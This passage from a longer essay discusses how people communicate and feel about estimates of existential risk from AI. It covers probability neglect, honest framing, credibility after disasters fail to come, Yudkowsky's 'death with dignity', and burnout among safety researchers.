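People often respond weakly to a change in probability when they can vividly imagine the outcome. In 2001, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. When the threat was losing $20, the median answers at the same probabilities were $1 and $18.

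People who feel strongly about an outcome tend to focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. Someone who imagines her children dying in a pandemic pictures the same thing whether the chance is 20% or 2%.

Coleman and colleagues found something similar in one experiment with 568 Americans, half of whom took a 10- to 15-minute course in calculating expected value. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. Yet both groups gave preventing extinction almost the same priority compared with healthcare, education and other issues (−0.69 and −0.68 on a scale from −3 to +3).

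This is weaker evidence of probability neglect than it seems, because the course also taught people that unlikely disasters can deserve priority if enough is at stake. That lesson may have offset the effect of their lower estimates. But another experiment, with 1,000 people, also suggests that priorities are hard to change. Half the participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. They then set a lower threshold for human extinction than the other participants did (a median of 9.5% rather than 20%), but gave preventing extinction about the same priority.

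Someone who announces that her estimate has fallen from 20% to 2% shouldn't assume her audience will become a tenth as worried. Some people may hardly react, and others may hear only that the danger has gone down. She can help by explaining how the change affects a decision, for example that she would still fund research but no longer supports a ban.

### What people think is bad about extinction

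A speaker may also wrongly assume that her listeners share her reasons for caring about extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

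The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the comparison, thought losing the last 20% of humanity mattered more than losing the first 80%, because it would also end humanity's future. Among British participants who gave the expected ranking, only 23% agreed. The others apparently focused on the immediate deaths, most of which would already occur if 80% of humanity died.

Several changes to the question raised the share of people who agreed with Parfit. It was 44% when the victims were zebras and 47% when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. It was 50% when the text pointed out that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and 77% when it described that future as wonderful. In an American sample, agreement rose from 19% to 39% with the reminder of a long future and to 67% with the description of a wonderful one, but the infertility version made no clear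 difference.

Graphic descriptions of death may therefore be a bad way to explain why extinction would be worse than other disasters, because they emphasize a harm that other disasters also cause. If the speaker's case about a 2% risk of extinction depends on future generations, she needs to say so. Her listeners don't have to agree with Parfit to accept a case based on the 160 million expected deaths among people alive today.

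She should also be wary of polls that seem to show public support, because support looks much stronger when a question doesn't make people choose between specific goals. In Schubert and colleagues' first study, Americans on average thought that reducing extinction risk was more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and healthcare. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. But when people in another of their surveys had to rank eight issues, they put preventing extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

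### For and against publishing a number

The best reason to publish a p(doom) is that words such as "serious" and "low" mean different things to different people. Someone who called the risk serious at 20% might still call it serious at 2%, and her audience would not know she had changed her mind. If she gave a number, they could see the change and ask her about it.

One objection to giving plain numbers is that a number looks like a measurement. Other people can win money from a gambler who is too confident about football, but nobody can collect a bet on human extinction, so betting can't correct overconfident estimates of it in the same way. A forecaster who asks for donations also benefits from a high estimate, just as a company that sells a dangerous product benefits from a low one. Listeners may learn more from an explanation of how a particular development makes disaster more or less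 likely than from a number they can't check.

A warning can also work without a probability. The Doomsday Clock has never shown the probability of nuclear war, but people who see it close to midnight understand that scientists want governments to change course.

For a public talk, it makes sense to start with the explanation and give the number with its conditions. Funders and officials need the number to compare risks and set budgets. A speaker might say that AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 if current safety work continues, and 5% if it stops. She should add that her estimate used to be 20% and explain what changed her mind. "My p(doom) is 2%" is easier to remember, but a listener could take it to mean that the safety work is no longer needed.

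### Arguing for action at a low number

Many people with low estimates still want to persuade others to act, and they usually appeal to the stakes. They commonly value humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion, about ten years of world output. At that value, removing a one-in-a-thousand risk entirely would be worth $1 trillion, and a programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth $10 billion, which is still a large budget. They then argue that the world should be willing to spend the full $1 trillion, although that would be justified only if the spending removed the whole risk.

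People with low estimates also have a political reason to speak. If they all stay silent, officials will hear mostly from people who expect disaster and people who think the subject is nonsense. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may be better placed to suggest rules that reduce it without giving up most of the technology's benefits. That is a good reason for her to speak if she knows something about regulation, although a moderate estimate doesn't by itself make her proposals sensible.

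Listeners may suspect a trick when a speaker multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss. They may also think the probability is too low to justify what she is asking. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction in the next hundred years at 5% but said it would have to be 30% to make prevention society's top priority. The median Chinese answers were 15% and 40%. By those standards, a speaker who demands top priority weakens her case by giving an estimate of 2%.

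She doesn't need to ask for that much. The median American in the same research thought that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and should spend 11%. People may not have thought hard about those figures, and 11% of world income would be a vast sum. But their answers suggest that they would accept a request for somewhat more spending more readily than a claim that nothing else matters as much. The request is also easier to defend with a risk estimate of 2%.

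### Choosing a framing honestly

Every speaker leaves things out, and she can honestly choose an example because her audience will understand it, but her choices become dishonest when she expects listeners to leave with a belief she thinks is false. She could do this without saying anything untrue, by quoting only the highest published estimates, or by warning that disaster "could come within five years" when she thinks nearly all the risk lies after 2060.

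Vivid material needs care because of probability neglect. Suppose a speaker used to show a film about the end of the world when her estimate was 20%. The film will probably frighten people about as much now that her estimate is 2%. If she keeps showing it without mentioning the new estimate, she will overstate the danger as she sees it, even if every scene is as plausible as before. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* notes that some researchers object on ethical grounds to frightening people deliberately to change their behaviour. That objection seems too broad when the danger is real and the speaker describes its likelihood fairly, but it does apply to showing this film without the new estimate.

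Exaggerating a risk can lead people to make bad decisions, because the speaker can't control which decisions her number will affect. People usually defend exaggeration by arguing that others underreact to unprecedented dangers, so they need to hear 20% to behave as they should at 2%. A doctor could use the same reasoning to tell a patient that his risk of a heart attack was 20% instead of 2%, hoping that he would exercise more. The patient might instead agree to an operation that is worth the danger only if his risk is 20%. A government with an inflated estimate could likewise delay a useful technology when the delay does more harm than good.

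She may be equally tempted to exaggerate how well her solution works, since that claim most clearly strengthened fear appeals. For existential risk, it often has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers could fairly tell the public that searching for large asteroids works, because they had found nearly all of them. A researcher who has made today's AI systems better behaved can describe that result, but she shouldn't promise that the same method will control much more capable ones.

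The duty also covers good news. A fundraiser who lowers her estimate from 20% to 2% may worry that donors will become complacent if she tells them. But some of them gave because they believed the risk was 20%, and a few may have a better use for the money if it is 2%. She can tell them the new estimate, explain why she thinks the work is still worth funding, and let them decide.

### When the disaster does not come

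Overstating a risk also damages the speaker's credibility, and larger overstatements damage it more. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster's figure for the risk of disaster over the next ten years is as likely to be right as a figure of 2%. If ten years pass without a disaster, the listener should reduce the probability that the forecaster was right from 50% to 45% if she had said 20%, to 34% if she had said 50%, and to 9% if she had said 90%. People who sincerely said 20% would therefore have little to apologise for, unlike those who said 90%.

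Failed predictions of doom may make people doubt later warnings. Robins at first lowered his own estimate partly because past predictions of doom had failed. He later dropped that adjustment, but many listeners won't examine the old predictions as carefully as he did.

The evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring, since the unnecessary evacuation for Hurricane Bertha had little influence on people's decisions about the next storm. But hurricane forecasters are often visibly right. People who warn of extinction can't build up a record like that, because nobody would survive to confirm that they were right, and if their warnings lead to successful prevention, the danger may seem never to have been real.

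A speaker can partly protect herself by saying in advance what she expects to see if the work is succeeding, such as safeguards that stop real attacks, and what would suggest that the danger was never there. If her estimate is 2%, she should also say that she expects no catastrophe 98 times out of 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence against her estimate or for an estimate of zero.

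## Staying motivated when the estimate changes

A researcher whose estimate of existential risk has fallen from 20% to 2% may not want to go to work, even though her project is still worth doing. If her estimate had risen instead, she might feel too much dread to concentrate. Either way, she may wonder how worried she ought to feel.

### Whether mood should follow the probability

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people are wrong to try to match their mood to the state of the world. In an essay, he describes an internal "grim-o-meter" that rises with bad news. A student who hears she may fail a course becomes a little grimmer, which helps her study. But people also set the gauge by distant events, such as an earthquake in Nepal, and some feel guilty if they aren't grim enough for long enough.

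Soares thinks the gauge is too coarse for this. It has about seven settings, perhaps twelve, and if it measured the troubles of billions of people, it would stay at its maximum for life. If people recalibrated it to the normal range of events in their lifetimes, it would swing with news that hardly affects their daily lives. He also thinks the purpose of grimness is to help a person buckle down when the task in front of her gets harder, and that she should let it go when she has a chance to rest.

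The gauge's coarseness isn't a decisive objection. If each setting stood for ten times as many deaths as the one below it, twelve settings would cover everything from one death to a hundred billion, and a fall in risk from 20% to 2% would lower the reading by one setting. The argument about purpose is stronger, because feeling one setting less grim wouldn't help the researcher design a better experiment.

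The essay is part of *Replacing Guilt*, a series in which Soares tries to help people motivate themselves with what they care about instead of guilt. He wrote it because he suspected the previous three essays, on drawing strength from seeing how bad the world is, had made him sound brooding. He still wants readers to face suffering. Elsewhere in the series, he asks those who pass a beggar to notice the urge to ignore the person, make an excuse or blame a political party, and instead to stay with the pain until it turns into resolve.

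### Emotions that fit and emotions that help

If a man says there is a 50% chance that a catastrophe will kill his children, but feels nothing even when he thinks about it, his calm may still make his friends doubt that he believes it. People call this a missing mood because he lacks a feeling we would expect a sincere believer to have.

Philosophers distinguish between whether an emotion fits its object and whether it is useful to have. Fear fits danger, and guilt fits having done wrong, whatever effects the feelings have. A climber on a narrow ledge has good reason to be afraid, but if fear makes her hands shake, she would be safer without it. She can try to calm down without believing that the drop is any less dangerous.

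Soares's advice is mostly about which feelings are useful, while the suspicion about calm people is about which feelings fit the facts, so both can be right. Fear fits a 2% chance of extinction as well as a 20% chance, though it should presumably be milder at 2%. But it doesn't have to be constant. Grief over a parent's death remains fitting for life, yet nobody expects a daughter to grieve every hour. Similarly, someone who enjoys a picnic may still have taken in the danger. Whether her decisions change when her estimate does is a better test of that than whether she seems calm.

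Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has long worked on AI risk, partly defends guilt in *The missing mood about EA guilt*. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their careers and donations.) Many people she knows think guilt makes altruists miserable and less effective. Cotra agrees that some people undermine themselves by dwelling on their flaws. But she thinks guilt helps her, because without a sense of obligation she would have chosen much easier work.

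Cotra's main argument is that guilt shouldn't be judged by whether it is useful. People who advise against guilt would still want a man to feel guilty about hitting his children, whether or not the guilt made him more productive. They would have to show that doing too little for the world isn't a moral failing before they could conclude that nobody should feel guilty about it. Cotra imagines an atheist whose friend, a Catholic priest, feels guilty about his desires. The atheist could help him keep his vows or tell him that Catholicism is false, but it would be odd to leave the religion unchallenged and advise him to stop thinking in terms of "should". She also rejects the reply that most people hold themselves to a lower standard, because a soldier who deserts can reasonably feel guilty even though most people never join an army.

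Cotra is right that a feeling can be fitting even when it doesn't help. But guilt fits only wrongdoing, and receiving bad news isn't wrongdoing. If a researcher's estimate rises from 5% to 50%, fear or sorrow fits better. If it falls, she has no reason to feel guilty about having worried too much, unless she ignored good evidence because it threatened her job. Soares also leaves some room for guilt, as a healthy reminder for people who want to help and are doing nothing, but he thinks it has no further use once they are doing what they can.

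### Thinking about people out of reach

Cotra admires the guilt of Oskar Schindler, the factory owner who protected about 1,100 Jewish workers from the Nazis, and doubts he would have done more if he had felt less of it. *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2014) begins with a film scene in which Schindler weeps over the people he didn't save. The three psychologists suggest that if he had thought about those people earlier, he might not have protected the ones he did. Nobody can test either claim about Schindler, but the psychologists tested the general idea. They use *pseudoinefficacy* to mean a false sense that helping is pointless, caused by thinking about others one can't help.

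*Pseudoinefficacy* (2015) reports an experiment with 94 Swedish students, who earned 70 kronor and then read a charity appeal. Some read about one starving child, and others read about two but learned that their money would go to only one of them. Those who read about one child offered 26.5 kronor on average, and those who read about two offered 20.2, about a quarter less. The second group didn't know which child would get the money, which may explain part of the difference. The article also describes coins in an envelope but later calls the donations hypothetical, so it is unclear whether the students gave up any money.

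The other experiments in the article told people exactly whom they could help, but measured only feelings. In the largest, 543 Americans rated the "warm glow" they expected from helping a child, from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 when they saw the child alone, 50.8 when they also saw one child they couldn't help, and 47.1 when they saw six, a total drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In two smaller experiments, Västfjäll and colleagues replaced the six children with other pictures. Neutral shapes made no difference, but unpleasant, unrelated pictures reduced the glow about as much as the six children did. If bad feelings from any source make helping less rewarding, Soares has a further reason to keep general gloom away from the work.

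Not everyone reacts in this way. The 2014 manuscript includes two studies of donations that the 2015 article leaves out. In one, 662 students saw one child they could help and six they couldn't, and imagined having $25 to give. The 203 who said the six had discouraged them offered $9.45 on average, while the 190 who said the six had motivated them offered $14.24. This doesn't show that seeing the six children changed anyone's donation, because people who were already generous may have described themselves as motivated. The other study had a comparison group. People who said they were discouraged offered at least $22 on average when they learned that other donors had already helped the six, compared with $13.30 when the six got no help. But only 51 of the 353 participants said they were discouraged.

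In the earlier example, one more career on a 10% risk prevented 80,000 expected deaths and left more than 799 million. A person who thinks mainly about the remaining deaths may feel that her career is pointless. The experiments with named children differ greatly from this case, but an older experiment that Västfjäll and colleagues cite is closer. People were less willing to send clean water that would save 4,500 refugees if the camp held 250,000 people than if it held 11,000. A researcher whose estimate rises may therefore lose motivation just as her work becomes more valuable. It may help her to remember that other people are working on the rest of the problem, just as the donors learned that the other children had help.

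### Death with dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about an extreme version of this problem on 1 April 2022. He thought humanity was almost certain not to solve AI alignment, and that people would struggle to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival took it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by the log-odds of survival. Work that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, whatever the odds were before. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%.

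Someone who can't work without a good chance of success might try to change her temperament, which is hard, or persuade herself to be more hopeful than the evidence justifies. Yudkowsky wanted to give such a person a goal she could reach.

Yudkowsky was particularly worried about false hope. People who reason "if that's true we're doomed, so I'll assume it isn't" usually do it more than once. After three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being right, they are planning for a situation that has less than a 1% chance of being real. He preferred to prepare for whatever good luck might come, without betting on a particular kind. He also thought a hopeless outlook didn't excuse lying or doing something extreme, since those schemes would fail too.

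His goal didn't require constant effort. He had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where effort matters most under the log-odds model, and had partly burned himself out. By 2022, he was allowing himself more rest.

Some readers found the idea discouraging. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the grim estimate and the log-odds measure for the sake of argument, but its author finds the framing depressing and unhelpful for improving the odds. (In card games, an "out" is a card that would rescue a losing player.) One commenter thought that adopting such a goal meant giving up, and another said the post had brought them to tears. Yudkowsky ended with a mock admission that the post was an April Fool's joke, which probably made it harder for readers to judge how seriously to take him. These are a few people's reactions, and others found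 the post bracing. A colleague of Yudkowsky's sensibly advised readers to try several ways of thinking about the problem and keep whichever worked for them.

Others disputed the odds. Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even without much more effort, and at those odds nobody needs to replace survival as a goal. Counting bits can also mislead people about where to work. One bit adds far more to the chance of survival when that chance is 50% than when it is 0.1%. Someone unsure which figure is right should therefore favour projects that help in the more hopeful case, but counting only bits would make both cases seem equally important.

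### Counting bits when the risk is low

The same is true when the risk is low. Halving a 0.1% risk may feel like no improvement, since survival seems certain either way, but it still counts as one bit. The table shows what doubling the odds of survival achieves at different levels of risk, counting only people alive today.

| Risk before | Risk after | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 8 million |
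| 50% | 33.3% | 1.3 billion |
| 5% | 2.6% | 195 million |
| 2% | 1.0% | 79 million |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 4 million |

Doubling the odds of survival earns the same dignity in every row. A person who measures her work in bits of dignity will therefore feel that it matters as much when the risk is 0.1% as when it is 5%, although doubling the odds at 5% prevents nearly fifty times as many expected deaths. Yudkowsky devised the measure to keep people working when they had little hope, but when the risk is low, it could keep them working on a problem they should leave.

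She can avoid this by using bits to judge how well she is doing her job and expected deaths to decide whether it is the right job. A lifeguard on a quiet beach can be proud of how carefully she watches the water, but her manager may still be right to move her to a busier beach.

### Distress and burnout

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, discussed the mental health of people who work on existential risks. His team had surveyed people working on serious but neglected problems, including existential risk and factory farming. Of the 80 who answered, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 60% felt like impostors, 59% reported burnout, 56% guilt and 54% anxiety. Hopelessness or depression affected 29%, and fear of death 22%. About half said these problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered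 cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and it was more common for people to be under long-lasting strain while still doing their jobs.

The 59% figure for burnout could be off by about 11 percentage points even with a random sample of 80 people, and people who are struggling may have been more likely to answer. The figures also combine several causes, so they don't show whether people with high risk estimates suffer more than people with low ones.

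Other evidence has similar gaps. The *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* found that depression and anxiety were the most common problems among 352 respondents, but its organisers wanted to learn about people who were struggling, not to measure how many there were. In *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist describes patterns among clients in the field that go well beyond fear of doom, but people who see a therapist aren't typical of their colleagues. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports a fair amount of burnout at an office shared by many AI safety organisations, though the report is based on one person's summer there.

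Ordinary working conditions may explain much of the distress. The most common complaints in Greenberg's survey would be familiar in any demanding job, and fear of death was among the least common. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Many people in AI safety depend on short fellowships and grants, as young academics depend on temporary contracts. A therapist might reply that AI safety has more money than most academic fields but seems to produce as much distress. Without a study comparing similar jobs, nobody can say how much distress the subject itself adds.

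When someone's estimate falls, the good news may help her sleep if dread of extinction was keeping her awake, but it won't if the cause was a contract that ends in March. Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed Greenberg, describes fear as an alarm that suits short bursts of drastic action but can't sustain anyone for months or years. This agrees with Salamon's advice about long emergencies, and it applies whether the estimate is 5% or 50%.

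### Two researchers

Ruth and Sam are hypothetical researchers who work on the same risk. Over a year, Ruth's estimate of the risk falls from 50% to 5%, and Sam's rises from 5% to 50%. The value of their work may not have changed, or Ruth's may be worth a tenth as much as she thought and Sam's ten times as much, depending on how their work lowers the risk.

Ruth should first ask whether her project addresses the remaining 5% risk. If she studies a kind of accident that she now thinks can't happen, she should stop, even if she loves the work. If the good news was about a different danger, her project may be as valuable as ever. She should also compare it with work on other risks, and reconsider anything she accepted only because she thought the risk was 50%, such as working every weekend or supporting a ban on the technology.

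A researcher's promises to colleagues and the care she takes over her results shouldn't depend on the estimate. If dread used to motivate her and has faded, curiosity or the company of her colleagues may be enough to keep her going. If nothing does, that is a reason to leave, because researchers do less good when they are bored.

Ruth may be deciding out of relief if she stopped reading counterarguments as soon as her estimate became comfortable, or if she wants to drop tasks the new evidence doesn't bear on. She should be especially careful if she already wanted to leave. Exhaustion is a good reason to rest, but it isn't evidence about the risk. She can take a holiday without first convincing herself that the danger has passed.

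Sam should ask whether his project would still help if the problem is as hard as a 50% risk suggests, and whether the danger is also closer than he thought. He may need to change projects. Even if his work is now worth ten times as much, he can't do ten times as much of it. Going from 40 hours a week to 60 would increase his output by half at most, and by less if he gets tired, while moving to a project three times as effective would triple what he achieves. He still needs sleep and friends, and misleading people is no more justified than it was when his estimate was 5%.

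Fear may be driving Sam's decisions if he can't say what the extra hours are for, spends his evenings reading alarming news he will never use, or feels ashamed of resting. It may also be driving them if a drastic plan attracts him mainly because "we're doomed otherwise".

Over the past year, Ruth's estimate has fallen from 50% to 5%, and Sam's has risen from 5% to 50%. Sam thought the work was worth doing at 5%. If Ruth now finds it pointless at 5%, she may know something about the work that Sam didn't, or she may be reacting to the size of the fall. Ruth worked steadily for years at 50%, so Sam could ask her how she managed it before he gives up his weekends. Someone without such a colleague can ask herself whether she would take her present job if she had always believed the new number. She can also wait two weeks before resigning, which is about a thousandth of a forty-year career.
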